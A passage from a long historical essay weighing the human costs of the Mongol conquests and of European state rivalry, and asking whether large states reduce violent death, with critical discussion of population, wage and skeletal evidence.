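China accounts for most of the estimated death toll. McEvedy and Jones thought that killing and flight had removed at least three quarters of the north's population, and that China as a whole had lost about 35 million people, perhaps a third of its population. For other regions, the magazine History Revealed gives 2.5 million deaths in the conquest of Iran and Afghanistan in 1219–22 and about a million in the European campaign of 1237–42. The combined total is 38.5 million if 35 million people died in China, or 13.5 million if 10 million did.

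Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their population figures and concluded that most of those before 1500 are little more than guesses. They often seem to have picked a round growth rate and calculated the population from it. In other cases they estimated how many people a certain kind of economy could feed. They were frank about this: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Later databases are not an independent check, because the economist Angus Maddison copied most of McEvedy and Jones's early figures into his own.

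China did have censuses, which the demographer John Durand compiled in 1960. But he warned that the Mongol counts were probably very incomplete, which would exaggerate the fall in population.

### What happened in north China?

Before the invasion, the Jin dynasty ruled northern China and the Southern Song ruled the south. *China under the Mongols*, a university lecture outline, puts the combined population of the two states at 120 million in 1200. It gives 70 million for 1290, under the Yuan (the Mongol dynasty in China), and 60 million for 1393, under the early Ming. The drop of 10 million between 1290 and 1393 came after the conquest, so it should not be counted among the conquest's victims.

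The number of registered households in the north fell much further. The official history of the Jin gives two conflicting totals for 1207, about 7.7 and 8.4 million. In 1235, a year after the Jin fell, Mongol officials counted fewer than 900,000. If every missing household had died out, the war would have killed about nine families in ten.

Many of the missing were alive, as after the An Lushan rebellion. Mongol princes and commanders had taken people as dependants or slaves on their estates, where census officials didn't list them. The historian Timothy Brook argues that this serfdom hid a huge part of the population, while Frederick Mote attributes more of the fall to bad record-keeping. Large numbers of northerners also fled south. *Destruction under the Mongol Empire* suggests, without citing a source, that southern China might have had 40 million unregistered people, which would reduce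 the loss between 1200 and 1300 from 60 million to 20 million.

An enormous number of people must also have died, though soldiers can't have killed most of them directly. *The Mongol Khanates* (Ringmar, 2019) puts the Mongol army at no more than 100,000 men. To kill 35 million people, each would have had to kill 350, although Chinese troops also fought beside them. Hunger and disease could kill far more. In 1232 an epidemic struck the Jin capital, Kaifeng, after a Mongol siege, and according to the Jin history, more than 900,000 bodies were carried out of the city in fifty days. That number is hard to believe, but disease does spread easily in crowded, starving cities.

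Whether the Mongols are to blame for a famine depends on its cause. An army that takes the seed grain and drives farmers off their land is responsible for the hunger that follows. But the Yellow River had already broken its banks and changed course in 1194, before Genghis Khan ruled the steppe, and the whole period was unusually cold, with more droughts and floods. The catastrophe in the north clearly killed millions of people, though nobody can say whether the toll was five million or twenty-five million.

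After the Mongols conquered northern China, some of their nobles reportedly wanted to turn the farmland into pasture, but the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded the ruler, Ögedei, that taxing the farmers would bring in more.

### How big were the cities of Khurasan?

We have chronicles instead of censuses for Khurasan, a region covering north-eastern Iran and parts of neighbouring countries. The historian Ibn al-Athir reported about 700,000 dead at Merv. Persian accounts give 1.3 million for Merv and 1.75 million for Nishapur.

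These cities were almost certainly too small for that. Hangzhou, the Southern Song capital, had about 900,000 people, or perhaps 1.5 million with its suburbs, according to estimates that Li Bozhong cites in *Was There a “Thirteenth-and-Fourteenth-Century Turning-Point”?* The rice fields of the Yangzi delta fed Hangzhou, whereas Merv was an oasis beside a desert. Villagers may have crowded into Merv and Nishapur when the Mongols approached, but probably not millions of them.

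The death toll given for Urgench, another Central Asian city, seems to come from multiplication. The Persian historian Juvaini wrote that 50,000 soldiers each had to execute 24 people, which makes 1.2 million. ZME Science (2014) notes that modern scholars consider this logistically implausible.

The historian John Masson Smith estimated that Persia's population fell from 2.5 million before the invasions to 250,000 after them. If the first number is right, the chronicles' figure of 1.75 million people in Nishapur can't be, because that would have been 70 percent of the country's population.

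The chroniclers did not all have the same reason to exaggerate. Jones points out in *‘A Pox on the Pax!’*, a master's thesis on the written sources, that Juvaini governed Iraq for the Mongols, while his contemporary Juzjani had fled from them to Delhi. Both describe near-total slaughter despite their opposing loyalties, so the massacres were probably real. But their agreement is weaker evidence for the numbers, because the Mongols wanted neighbouring cities to expect annihilation, since cities that did were more likely to surrender.

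Damage to irrigation may have killed people long after the armies had left. Farmers in dry regions depended on channels that silted up if nobody maintained them, so a massacre one year could cause harvests to fail the next. Merv was still in ruins in the middle of the fourteenth century.

### Who escaped the worst?

| Region | Estimated population before and after conquest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
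| North China | Fell by three quarters or more (McEvedy and Jones) | Includes people who fled, and relies on incomplete censuses |
| Lower Yangzi delta | Rose from 8 to 10 million (Li) | The first figure rests on three of the seven prefectures |
| Persia | Fell from 2.5 million to 250,000 (Smith) | Nobody had counted the population |
| Hungary | Fell from 2 million to as little as 1 million | An upper estimate of the loss |
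| European Russia | Fell from 7.5 to 7 million (McEvedy and Jones) | The change is smaller than the likely error |

The estimates for Europe also conflict. If Hungary lost a million people and the Rus lands half a million, the European campaign killed at least 1.5 million people, not the million that History Revealed gives. In the Rus lands, the Mongols sacked Ryazan, Vladimir and Kyiv but turned back before reaching Novgorod in the north.

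The Yangzi delta fared best. By the time the Mongols reached it in the 1270s, they had largely given up massacres, and Li calls the occupation of southern China relatively bloodless. Some of the delta's population growth may have come from refugees or better counting, but there is no sign of a collapse. The western region of Sichuan, where Song fortresses held out for decades, suffered far more.

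Mongol commanders usually offered to spare a city if it surrendered and paid a tax, which Ringmar puts at 10 percent. If it resisted, they might kill everyone except the craftsmen and others they could use. Resistance therefore explains much of the difference in how cities were treated, but not all of it. Jones describes Persian accounts in which the Mongols offered peace to the Tanguts, whose kingdom lay north-west of China, and then attacked them anyway. Those who submitted could also face heavy demands. Korea had to send 20,000 horses, 10,000 bolts of silk, and large numbers of children and artisans as slaves. And peasants sheltering in a city had no say in whether its governor surrendered.

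### Who gained from the Mongol peace?

The historian Janet Abu-Lughod argued in 1989 that Mongol rule linked regional markets from Europe to China, and that by 1300 this had "made prosperity pandemic". Jones objects that historians seldom define the Pax Mongolica and often use it as an explanation without showing that it existed. Much of the praise is based on art and scholarship from the courts, which can't show how farmers lived.

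Travellers did gain. Ringmar reports that the Mongols protected them, lowered taxes on trade and made regular business trips from Persia to China possible. Seshat, a database of historical societies, lists 1,400 relay stations in China where messengers could change horses. The stations were 25 to 50 km apart, enough to cover 35,000 to 70,000 km of road. But the Yuan, the Mongol dynasty in China, made particular households supply the horses, fodder and food, and their children inherited the duty.

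Mongol nobles also gave merchants silver to trade with, in partnerships known as *ortoq*, and the two shared the profit. Some merchants lent the silver to north Chinese families who couldn't pay their taxes, at interest of up to 100 percent a year. At that rate, a family that borrowed one ingot and paid nothing back owed eight after three years. Ögedei eventually limited what lenders could collect, which suggests that the problem was serious.

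Nobody has continuous figures for the volume of trade across the continent. The evidence comes mostly from travellers, merchants' papers and scattered tax records, which show that long-distance trade existed but not how much it added to ordinary incomes. Overland trade can't have added much to the food supply. If a camel carries 200 kg and a person eats 250 kg of grain a year, a caravan of a thousand camels could feed only 800 people for a year, even if the camels ate none of it. Merchants therefore carried silk, spices and other goods that were valuable for their weight, and few peasants could buy them.

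Peasants had more to gain from new crops and skills. The historian Thomas Allsen has shown that cooks, doctors and astronomers exchanged knowledge across the empire. Cotton growing spread in the Yangzi delta under the Yuan and eventually gave ordinary people cheaper, warmer clothes. But Chinese farmers further south had grown cotton before the Mongols came, and Li attributes the delta's growth mainly to its own economy rather than to changes of government.

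### Did Mongol rulers lighten their subjects' burdens?

In Iran, Ghazan, who ruled from 1295 to 1304, tried to restrain his officials. According to his vizier, Rashid al-Din, he fixed the tax rates, displayed them publicly so that collectors couldn't invent new ones, and stopped messengers from living off the villages they passed through. These measures would have helped peasants if officials obeyed them. But Rashid al-Din was the driving force behind the reforms, and critics have accused him of making earlier Mongol rulers look worse to show how badly Iran needed the changes. Even if his account is accurate, Ghazan was mostly correcting abuses by his own dynasty, and he came to the throne 74 years after the sack of Merv in 1221, when even the youngest survivors would have been in their seventies.

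In China, the Yuan ranked its subjects, with Mongols first, then other foreigners, then northern Chinese, and southern Chinese last. Yet southerners may have been better off than northerners, since the conquest had done less damage in the south. Li reports that many people at the time called the Yuan period an age of peace and prosperity, though few of these writers can have been peasants. In 1351 the government called up about 150,000 labourers to repair the Yellow River's course, and rebellion broke out among people already suffering from floods and hunger.

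### How long did the peace last?

The Mongol empire had only about thirty years of general internal peace, although some definitions of the Pax Mongolica cover a century. From 1260, Genghis Khan's grandsons Kublai and Ariq Böke fought for the throne, and the empire split into four khanates: the Yuan in China, the Ilkhanate in Iran, the Golden Horde in the Rus lands and western steppe, and the Chagatai khanate in Central Asia. The Golden Horde and the Ilkhanate were at war in the Caucasus by 1262, and Kublai's cousin Qaidu fought the Yuan in Central Asia until his death in 1301. The khanates agreed to a general peace in 1304, but the Ilkhanate broke up after 1335.

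Trade often continued during these wars, and peasants didn't need peace across the whole continent. Farmers in the Yangzi delta had nearly eighty years without a major war, from the conquest of the 1270s until 1355. The khans' wars in the Caucasus didn't reach them, but put farmers there in the path of two Mongol armies.

### Was the Black Death a cost of connection?

The trade routes that the Mongols are credited with making safer may also have carried plague. Geneticists led by Maria Spyrou reported in 2022 that people buried near Lake Issyk-Kul, in what is now Kyrgyzstan, had plague when they died in 1338 and 1339. The strain was ancestral to the one that caused the Black Death in Europe less than a decade later. The lake lay inside the Chagatai khanate and near major trade routes, so Mongol connections may well have helped the disease spread. But the graves don't show how it got from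 there to the Black Sea.

In the best-known story, a Mongol army besieging the Italian trading port of Caffa in Crimea catapulted the corpses of plague victims over the walls in 1346. The historian Hannah Barker has argued that grain ships better explain how the plague spread. Italian merchants resumed shipments from the Black Sea in 1347, after an embargo against the Golden Horde ended, and rats or fleas could have travelled with the grain. If she is right, the plague spread through renewed trade after war had delayed it.

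The evidence for China is much weaker. Durand and the historian William McNeill thought plague had killed a great many people there, but Li considers an epidemic on the European scale unproven. He points to a study by Robert Hymes that found no fall in life expectancy among elite Chinese families between 1040 and 1374. The study doesn't rule out a major epidemic, because the poor could have died at a higher rate than these families.

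Europe might have suffered the second plague pandemic even without the Mongols. Plague had reached the Mediterranean in 541, when no single empire controlled the routes across Asia. The Mongols may have made the second pandemic more likely or brought it sooner, but it would be a mistake to blame them for all its deaths.

### Can later gains pay for earlier deaths?

Whether the Mongol Empire's gains outweighed its losses depends on how much the peace raised incomes. Suppose the conquest killed 10 million people who would each have lived another 25 years, a loss of 250 million years of life. Suppose also that the peace raised the incomes of 60 million people for eighty years. A 2 percent rise would be worth 96 million years of income, well below the loss, while a 6 percent rise would be worth 288 million, somewhat above it. We have no surviving evidence that could establish whether the rise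 was 2 percent, 6 percent or nothing, and the comparison also works only if a year of one person's income can replace a year of someone else's life.

The gains also depend on what would have happened otherwise. The Yangzi delta was peaceful for eighty years under the Yuan, but it had been fairly peaceful under the Song too, so most of that peace can't count as a benefit of the conquest. Khurasan might have had other wars if the Mongols had never come, though perhaps none as destructive.

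Adding up the harms and benefits, even reliably, would mean treating different people as if they were one person who suffered first and prospered later. A merchant travelling safely from Tabriz to China in 1310 gained from the empire, and a farmer whose taxes Ghazan had limited may have gained too. The people killed at Merv in 1221 gained nothing from the later peace, and many of them left no descendants who could benefit.

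## What did ordinary Europeans gain and lose from rivalry among their states?

Defenders of the Mongol Empire weigh a later peace against earlier killing. The best-known defence of European rivalry rests on a similar comparison over a much longer period. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Scheidel argues that Europe's lasting division among many powers, or polycentrism, eventually made the modern world rich. He also writes, in an essay for the website Rorotoko, that this division caused a lot of suffering in Europe and around the world.

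### From the fall of Rome to the Industrial Revolution

Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's population, but Scheidel finds that no later power ruled more than about 20 percent. He examines seven occasions between the sixth century and Napoleon when someone might have built another empire on the Roman scale, and concludes that nobody came close. Western Europe lay far from the steppe, whose horsemen had helped push farming societies elsewhere into forming large states. Its early medieval kings had also lost the Roman tax system and couldn't pay for large armies. By the time later kings could pay for them, rival states were forming alliances against anyone who grew too strong.

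Weak kings had to bargain for money because landowners controlled most of the soldiers, the Church had its own authority and many towns governed themselves. But peasants seldom took part in the bargaining that produced parliaments, and a king and his nobles could reach an agreement at the peasants' expense.

Kings also had to keep up with each other. *The Great Escape*, Turchin's (2020) review of Scheidel's book, gives the example of Poland-Lithuania, which its neighbours divided up in the eighteenth century after its nobles and rulers stopped cooperating. States that wanted to avoid this copied their rivals' cannon, drill and methods of finance.

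Rivalry among states made new ideas harder to suppress, because a ruler could ban a book in his own lands but not in his neighbour's. Hume wrote in 1742 that division into small states helped learning by limiting both authority and power. The economic historian Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that competition among states checked arbitrary rule and helped inventions spread. Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2017) adds that scholars across Europe shared a culture and wrote to each other, so an idea that one prince suppressed could still find readers elsewhere. Scheidel warns against mistaking this for tolerance, since for a long time the authorities failed to crush dissent only because they couldn't coordinate.

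According to Scheidel, these conditions produced, over the centuries, the inventions and institutions behind the Industrial Revolution. Output then grew faster than population for long enough to break the Malthusian equilibrium, about 1,300 years after the western empire fell.

### When did wages and heights improve?

Allen (2001), in *The Great Divergence in European Wages and Prices from the Middle Ages*, found that real incomes fell in most European cities between 1500 and 1750 and held steady in the leading economies. So workers in the north-west pulled ahead mainly because workers elsewhere got poorer.

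Output per head looks better in a few places. Voigtländer and Voth cite estimates that between 1500 and 1700 it rose by 180 percent in the Netherlands, 75 percent in Britain and 28 percent in Spain, and hardly at all in Italy. *The Little Divergence and the Birth of the first Modern Economy* (2016) quotes the historian Jan Luiten van Zanden, who similarly limits growth between 1500 and 1800 to the lands around the North Sea and thinks incomes in the rest of Europe were "static at best". Even the British increase works out to only 12 percent over a forty-year working life.

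Voigtländer and Voth also write that incomes per head did not return to their level under Richard III, who died in 1485, until Queen Victoria's reign. That can't be true if British incomes rose by 75 percent between 1500 and 1700. The claim about Victoria fits the wage evidence better, since a day's pay was unusually high after the Black Death. Output per head can grow while a day's pay stagnates if people work more days or landowners and merchants take most of the gain.

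People do seem to have worked more days. In *Unreal Wages?*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf studied English men on annual contracts, whose yearly income is known directly. They conclude that earlier estimates assumed too many working days in the Middle Ages and too few during the Industrial Revolution. On their figures, modern growth began more than two centuries earlier than most historians had thought, but it was driven by people working more days a year, so workers gave up rest for the extra income.

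The health of people in England, one of the two great success stories of the period, also shows little benefit from rivalry. Average male height fell by 4 or 5 cm in the seventeenth century, as we saw earlier, and Voigtländer and Voth report that life expectancy dropped from 40 years in 1580 to about 32 in 1700.

Most of these wage figures come from towns, but most Europeans lived in villages. Ridolfi (2019), in *Six Centuries of Real Wages in France*, notes that the evidence for a gap between north-western Europe and the rest comes mostly from leading cities. EHES's *The decline of a fully matured economy* (2026), which presents new wage series for Venice and its countryside, cautions that urban wages are a poor guide to how the majority lived where urban and rural labour markets were only loosely connected. The evidence that city wages failed to rise is therefore clearer than the evidence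 about what happened to peasants.

### What did the wars cost?

In a footnote quoted in a Cato Institute review, Scheidel calls talk of competition between states "a euphemism for pointless warfare and consumer-unfriendly protectionism".

At least one of Europe's great powers was at war in 95 years of the sixteenth century, 94 of the seventeenth, 78 of the eighteenth and 40 of the nineteenth. Voigtländer and Voth, who take these numbers from the sociologist Charles Tilly, also count 443 European wars with 1,071 major battles between 1500 and 1800, but only 23 major battles in China between 1350 and 1800. That comparison must exaggerate the difference, because Chen and Ma list about 1.8 Chinese battles a year under the Yuan, Ming and Qing. At that rate there would have been roughly 800 over the same 450 years, though many were small.

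The Thirty Years' War was the worst of the European wars. It began in 1618 as a revolt in Bohemia against the Habsburg dynasty and drew in Denmark, Sweden, Spain and France before it ended in 1648. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that Germany lost about a third of its population, while the Soviet Union lost nearly 15 percent in the Second World War. Some historians prefer 15 to 20 percent for Germany, and in parish and tax records, people who fled can look like people who died.

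The losses also varied by region. Estimates that go back to the historian Günther Franz range from very little in parts of the north-west to more than half the population in Pomerania, Mecklenburg and Württemberg. When imperial troops took the city of Magdeburg in 1631, an estimated 20,000 of its 35,000 inhabitants died, and more than nine in ten homes burned.

Relatively few of the war's victims died by violence. Armies usually took their food from the places they passed through, and a village could not feed one for long. Suppose 300 villagers had just stored a year's grain, at 250 kg each. An army of 20,000 soldiers, each eating a kilogram a day, would finish it in less than four days, and their horses would still need fodder. If the soldiers also took the seed and the oxen, there would be no harvest the next year. *The Economic Legacy of Warfare* (Cassidy, Dincecco and Onorato, 2015) also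 stresses that many of war's costs fell on rural people.

Soldiers also carried typhus, smallpox and plague into isolated villages. In 1628 Cardinal Richelieu sent 6,000 to 8,000 men from La Rochelle to fight in northern Italy. They spread plague along the way, which may have killed up to a million people. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that war raised Europe's average death rate by up to a third.

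### Did war deaths make the survivors richer?

Voigtländer and Voth argue that these deaths are a main reason Europe was richer than Asia before it industrialised. The Black Death left survivors with more land each and with incomes above subsistence. Rulers taxed the surplus and spent most of it on war. War spread disease, which kept the population down, so people continued to have more land and higher incomes, which rulers could tax again. Early modern armies killed people without destroying much else that mattered to farming. Wooden houses were quick to rebuild and herds soon recovered. Their model, in *The Three Horsemen of Riches* (2012), reproduces Europe's higher incomes in 1700 without any technological progress. They grant that wars did harm in the short run.

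Suppose a country loses a third of its people and, as in the imaginary valley at the start, its harvest is proportional to the square root of its population. The harvest falls by 18 percent, but it is divided among so many fewer people that each gets 22 percent more, which is a large survivor effect.

In their model, constant war makes Europeans richer but shortens their lives. War raises the death rate, so the population shrinks and incomes rise. Families have more children when they are better off, so births increase until they match deaths, with both rates higher than before. Incomes stay higher only as long as the death rate does. In a population of constant size, a higher death rate means a shorter average life. Life expectancy at birth is 33 years when 30 people per thousand die each year, and 28 years when 36 do.

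The evidence for the theory is suggestive at best. Countries that fought more wars between 1500 and 1700 did have faster income growth, but the correlation is only 0.28, so war frequency accounts for about 8 percent of the variation. The correlation may also exist because rich states could afford more wars. Voigtländer and Voth reject this explanation because they think population growth would have cancelled out any gains from better technology or government. But they acknowledge that some statistical studies find only a weak link between income and population growth in this period. If those studies are right, such gains could have lasted.

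The number of wars a country fought is also a poor guide to how many of its people died. England fought often, but no war of the period killed anything like a third of its population, and its incomes still grew faster than almost any other country's. Plague deaths can benefit survivors by freeing up land, but a plague can also ruin workshops and trade, so survivors don't always gain. Richelieu's army brought the plague to northern Italy, and urban Italy began a long decline in the middle of the seventeenth century. Rota and Weisdorf confirm this decline in *Italy and the Little Divergence in Wages and Prices*, using wage records from the building of St Peter's in Rome, and think epidemics may have started it.

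### Who paid outside Europe?

Figures for European wages also leave out the people whom Europeans conquered and enslaved. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that colonies were critical to Britain's growth because they supplied goods such as cotton and sugar that would otherwise have needed vast areas of farmland at home. Scheidel replies, according to Koyama, that rivalry sent Europeans overseas in the first place. Each state had a reason to pay for voyages before its competitors did. The Ming emperors sent out great fleets in the early fifteenth century, but they could stop when court politics changed because there was no rival Chinese state to continue the voyages.

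If Scheidel is right about this, any judgement of rivalry that counts the profits of overseas expansion must also count the harm to its victims. European ships carried off about 12.5 million Africans in the Atlantic slave trade, according to historians' database of shipping records, and nearly two million died during the crossing. Voigtländer and Voth cite an estimate that European diseases killed at least three quarters of the people of Mesoamerica.

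Not all of this was due to rivalry. Smallpox would probably have reached the Americas with sailors from a united Europe too, and Rome and the Mongols took slaves without pressure from equal rivals. But the slaves who grew a Dutch labourer's sugar in 1700 were also ordinary people, and his wage doesn't measure how they lived.

### Was rivalry really the cause?

Pomeranz held that the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. He thought Britain then pulled ahead partly because of its colonies and partly because it had coal in convenient places. If he was right about coal, much of the difference was geological luck. Later research has weakened his claim that the two regions were equally prosperous. Voigtländer and Voth cite studies that find Chinese wages already behind European ones by 1550, and incomes in the delta falling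 in the early modern period. The point about coal survives, because Britain would have needed fuel for its steam engines even if its wages were already higher.

Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong defend Chinese unity more directly in *Before and Beyond Divergence* (2011). In their account, unity gave the Chinese long periods of peace, light taxes and an enormous internal market, while war held Europe back. War also drove European manufacturers behind city walls, where labour was expensive relative to capital, so they had more reason to use machines. Rivalry may therefore have helped cause industrialisation, but by accident and after centuries of mostly doing harm.

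Even reviewers who like Scheidel's book doubt parts of it. Turchin accepts that competition between states was decisive but is unconvinced that the division of power inside them, among kings, nobles, cities and the Church, mattered much. If he is right, parliaments were less important to growth than Scheidel thinks. He also considers verbal "what if" arguments too loose and wants explicit mathematical models. *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West*, a critical review in Jacobin, objects that it is hard to single out one cause because different parts of the world influenced each other, with gunpowder and printing, for example, being Chinese inventions.

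Many other divided regions never industrialised on their own. Turchin says Southeast Asia and southern India, like western Europe, lay beyond the reach of the steppe and lacked a succession of large empires. Stephen Davies's review in the magazine Reason also treats Southeast Asia as the exception among Eurasia's densely populated regions. The city-states of classical Greece and medieval Italy grew rich, and Koyama reports an estimate that Britain's output per head did not overtake that of fifteenth-century Italy until after 1800. But he thinks such small states couldn't afford the rising cost of defence, and that post-Roman Europe was unusual in having many medium-sized states. Most of those states didn't industrialise first either.

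Scheidel can reply that rivalry was necessary but not sufficient for modern growth. These regions are consistent with that claim, but it is very hard to test because industrialisation began independently only once and everyone else could then copy it.

Even if Scheidel's claim is correct, the Europeans who gained most from rivalry were born after about 1850, two centuries after the wars of the 1630s. He writes that "humanity paid a staggering price for modernity", and most of the people who suffered died before there were any benefits. His argument gives no reason to think that a farmer in Württemberg in 1635 was better off than he would have been under a settled empire.

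## Do large states reduce violent death?

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them live in fear of violent death, because they attack each other for gain, strike first when they expect an attack, and fight over insults. He thought almost any ruler was better than that. Modern writers have turned his argument into a testable historical claim that states, especially large ones, reduce the share of people who die by violence.

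### Why a ruler would stop feuds

Even a ruler who cares only about revenue can gain from stopping violence among his subjects. Suppose two villages harvest 1,000 sacks of grain each, and a king takes a tenth, or 200 sacks in all. One village then raids the other, steals 200 sacks, burns another 200 and kills several farmers. The king can still tax the stolen grain, since one of his subjects has it, but he loses his share of the burned grain and will have fewer farmers next year. He gains from punishing raiders if catching them costs less than the revenue he saves. Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) compares such a ruler to a farmer who stops his animals from killing each other.

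The sociologist Norbert Elias described a slower effect in *The Civilizing Process* (1939). Once European kings controlled most of the armed force in their lands, nobles got ahead by winning favour at court instead of by fighting. They learned to control their tempers, and other classes copied their manners. The historian Ian Morris comes closest to defending empire itself, arguing in *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014) that conquest made people safer in the long run because it created larger states whose rulers then suppressed violence within them. He estimates that 10 to 20 percent of people in Stone Age societies died violently, compared with 1 to 2 percent in the twentieth century, including the world wars.

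But the king in the example gains from preventing only some kinds of killing. Violent deaths include homicide (counting feuds and private raids), war between states, civil war, and killing by the state itself through executions, massacres and forced labour. The argument is strongest for homicide. A king who expects to profit from conquering his neighbour has no reason to avoid that war, and he may think massacring rebels will protect his revenue.

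Unification ends war between the states of a region by definition, but it doesn't necessarily save lives. If two provinces fight after unification, historians call it a civil war, and just as many people may die. Killing by the state is the hardest kind to count because the officials responsible often kept the only records, as they did for the convicts who died working for Qin.

### How violent was life without states?

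Pinker estimated that 15 percent of people in the Paleolithic, the period before farming, died by violence. Wismayer reports in *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, that Kemp rejects this picture, relying on a 2013 survey by the anthropologists Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli. They examined records of almost 3,000 Paleolithic skeletons from more than 400 sites and found only one case of mass conflict, a cemetery in Sudan where at least 38 of 64 people showed signs of a violent death. The survey is good evidence against constant large-scale war but weaker evidence against murder, since people in small bands could have killed each other one at a time.

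*Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* compiles data on 2,363 people from six regions of stone-age Europe. On average, 10.9 percent had a skull injury, and 3.2 percent had one that probably killed them. The blog post *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so* summarises a wider review by the criminologist Manuel Eisner and Peng. In that review, 1 to 3 percent of people in ordinary cemeteries had a skull injury from around the time of death.

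These figures are far below 15 percent, but they leave out fatal wounds to parts of the body other than the skull. If only one violent death in three left a mark on the skull, 3 percent would become 9 percent. Judging by the skeletons, Pinker's estimate looks too high, but nobody knows the right multiplier, so we can't calculate the true figure.

### The first states in the Middle East

*Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE* (Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak, 2023) compiles data on 3,539 people aged 15 or over from what are now Turkey, Iraq, Iran, Syria, Lebanon, Israel and Jordan. The study counted weapon wounds and injuries to the skull above where a hat brim would sit, because blows tend to land there while accidents usually affect lower parts of the head. By this measure, 323 people, or 9.1 percent, had suffered violence.

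Violence peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, when the first cities and early states were forming. Baten and colleagues suggest that the crowded new towns had growing inequality and rulers too weak to settle disputes. Violence then fell as kingdoms developed written laws, courts and larger administrations. In the Middle Bronze Age (2000 to 1550 BCE), injuries were about one sixth as common as at the peak, after adjusting for region and type of site. (The article calls this a decline of about 6 percent, apparently because of a slip in converting a logarithm. The coefficient of –1.815 corresponds to a fall of 84 percent.)

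This supports the pacification argument, but the safest period came after the empires of Akkad and Ur had fallen, when many city-states and kingdoms were competing for supremacy, often by war. Baten and colleagues note that these states increasingly used professional soldiers and mercenaries, so ordinary people may have had less contact with the fighting. Soldiers who died on distant campaigns may also be missing from the cemeteries.

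According to Baten and colleagues, violence rose again between 1500 and 400 BCE, when drought and invasions brought down the Bronze Age states and new empires such as Assyria expanded. We can be fairly confident that violence fell as the first states matured, but not that it rose again when empires replaced them. Of the 333 Iron Age skeletons (1200 to 400 BCE), 209 come from Iran, which had the highest injury rate of any region, at 18.6 percent. None of the Middle Bronze Age skeletons come from Iran. Adjusted for region and battle sites, the estimated Iron Age rate is a third of the peak, compared with 45 percent of the peak for the Early Bronze Age. Only 65 skeletons date from the period between the Middle Bronze Age and the Iron Age (1550 to 1200 BCE).

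### The Andes before and under the Inca

The Inca conquered most of the Andes in the fifteenth century, less than a hundred years before the Spanish arrived in 1532. Archaeologists can therefore compare people who lived shortly before unification with people who lived under it. In *Patterns of War in the Andes*, Arkush and Tung (2013) tracked war through skull injuries and village locations, since people who fear attack move to hilltops and build walls. They found two waves of severe war before Inca rule, from 400 BCE to 100 CE and from 1000 to 1400 CE.

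The second wave followed a period dominated by two states, Wari and Tiwanaku. *Leveraging Multi‐Isotope Systems to Investigate Conflict* reports that in the Nazca highlands of Peru, skull injuries per person rose from an average of 0.10 during that period to 0.80 after it. Women, children and older people were especially likely to have been hit on the back of the head, perhaps while running away. According to the blog post *Broken Skulls and the State!*, the archaeologist Elizabeth Arkush finds that violence fell from the mid-fifteenth century, as Inca rule ended many local wars.

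Near the Inca capital, Cuzco, by contrast, severe skull injuries became about three times as common under the empire. In *Skeletal evidence for Inca warfare from the Cuzco region of Peru*, Andrushko and Torres examined 454 adults for large skull fractures that suggest war. They found them in 1 of 36 people from the period of Wari and Tiwanaku, 5 of 199 from the following period, and 17 of 219 from the time of the empire. None of the victims came from sites in the core of the Cuzco region, and some may have been injured fighting in the empire's wars. In Science News' *Inca takeovers not usually hostile*, the anthropologist Steven Wernke explains that many local leaders probably allied with the Inca, who generally used overwhelming force against those who resisted. The imperial skeletons come from both the conquests and the settled rule that followed, so they can't show whether these injuries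 became less common once the conquests were over.

Studies of the whole region find little benefit from states. McCool, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions*, analysed 7,983 adults from 116 sites over 10,000 years, of whom 21.3 percent had skull or face injuries. They used climate, population and political organisation to predict statistically whether a person had escaped injury. People were more likely to have escaped it where the climate was stable and population density was low. Political organisation made a difference of at most about one percentage point, and people under states did slightly worse.

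McCool and colleagues call this result tentative, partly because they could only sort societies into those without a state, those in a state, and those under the Inca. Their data also leave out massacre sites. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that the size of a state is the main influence on violence.

States may have affected deaths differently from injuries. Thomas Snyder and Arkush studied more than 8,600 adults. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Living in a state reduced the risk of lethal violence against women* (2024), they found that state rule "drastically" reduced lethal violence against women but not against men. But in UC Davis' *Being Part of a ‘Civilization’ Only Reduces Violence If You’re a Woman*, Snyder says violence fell "only for women, and only slightly then". Both accounts would fit a state that stopped raids on villages while sending men to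 fight elsewhere.

### Europe became more orderly without becoming one empire

The strongest evidence that states reduce violence comes from Europe, a continent divided among rival states. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), Eisner collected estimates of homicide from court and coroners' records across western Europe. In England, the rate fell from about 23 per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to about 1.5 in the eighteenth. Other regions started from higher rates, and most also saw large falls. Better medicine can't explain much of the decline before 1800, because surgeons could do little for a deep stab wound.

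Over the same centuries, Europe's great powers were almost constantly at war. A Londoner in 1700 was much less likely to die in a brawl than his ancestors had been, although England was about to enter another long war with France. So a medium-sized kingdom can keep order in its own territory without an empire over the whole region. War may even have helped, because kings could also govern their subjects through the tax offices and administrations they had built up to pay for armies.

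Differences within a single kingdom also suggest that enforcement mattered. *Broken Skulls and the State!* gives fourteenth-century homicide rates of 20 to 30 per 100,000 in London and York but 90 to 100 in Oxford. Oxford had only about 6,000 people, so its rate amounted to five or six killings a year. Three quarters of its known killers and victims were clerics, mostly students, whom the ordinary courts could not try and the church courts treated leniently. Oxford also had the lowest arrest rates. But it had unusually many young men living away from their families, and they might have been violent even under stricter courts.

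Effective states can't be the whole explanation. Italian cities developed courts and officials early, yet Italy's homicide rate was several times England's in the nineteenth century. The change in manners that Elias described might account for some of the difference, though it is much harder to measure than arrests.

A fall in homicide can also be small compared with deaths in war. If the English decline of about 21 deaths per 100,000 a year had happened all at once, it would have prevented deaths equal to about 6 percent of the population over the next three centuries. Germany lost more than twice that share in the Thirty Years' War, even by the lower estimates. A society's homicide rate can therefore fall steadily while its people remain exposed to the much larger danger of war.

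### Does population size explain the decline in war deaths?

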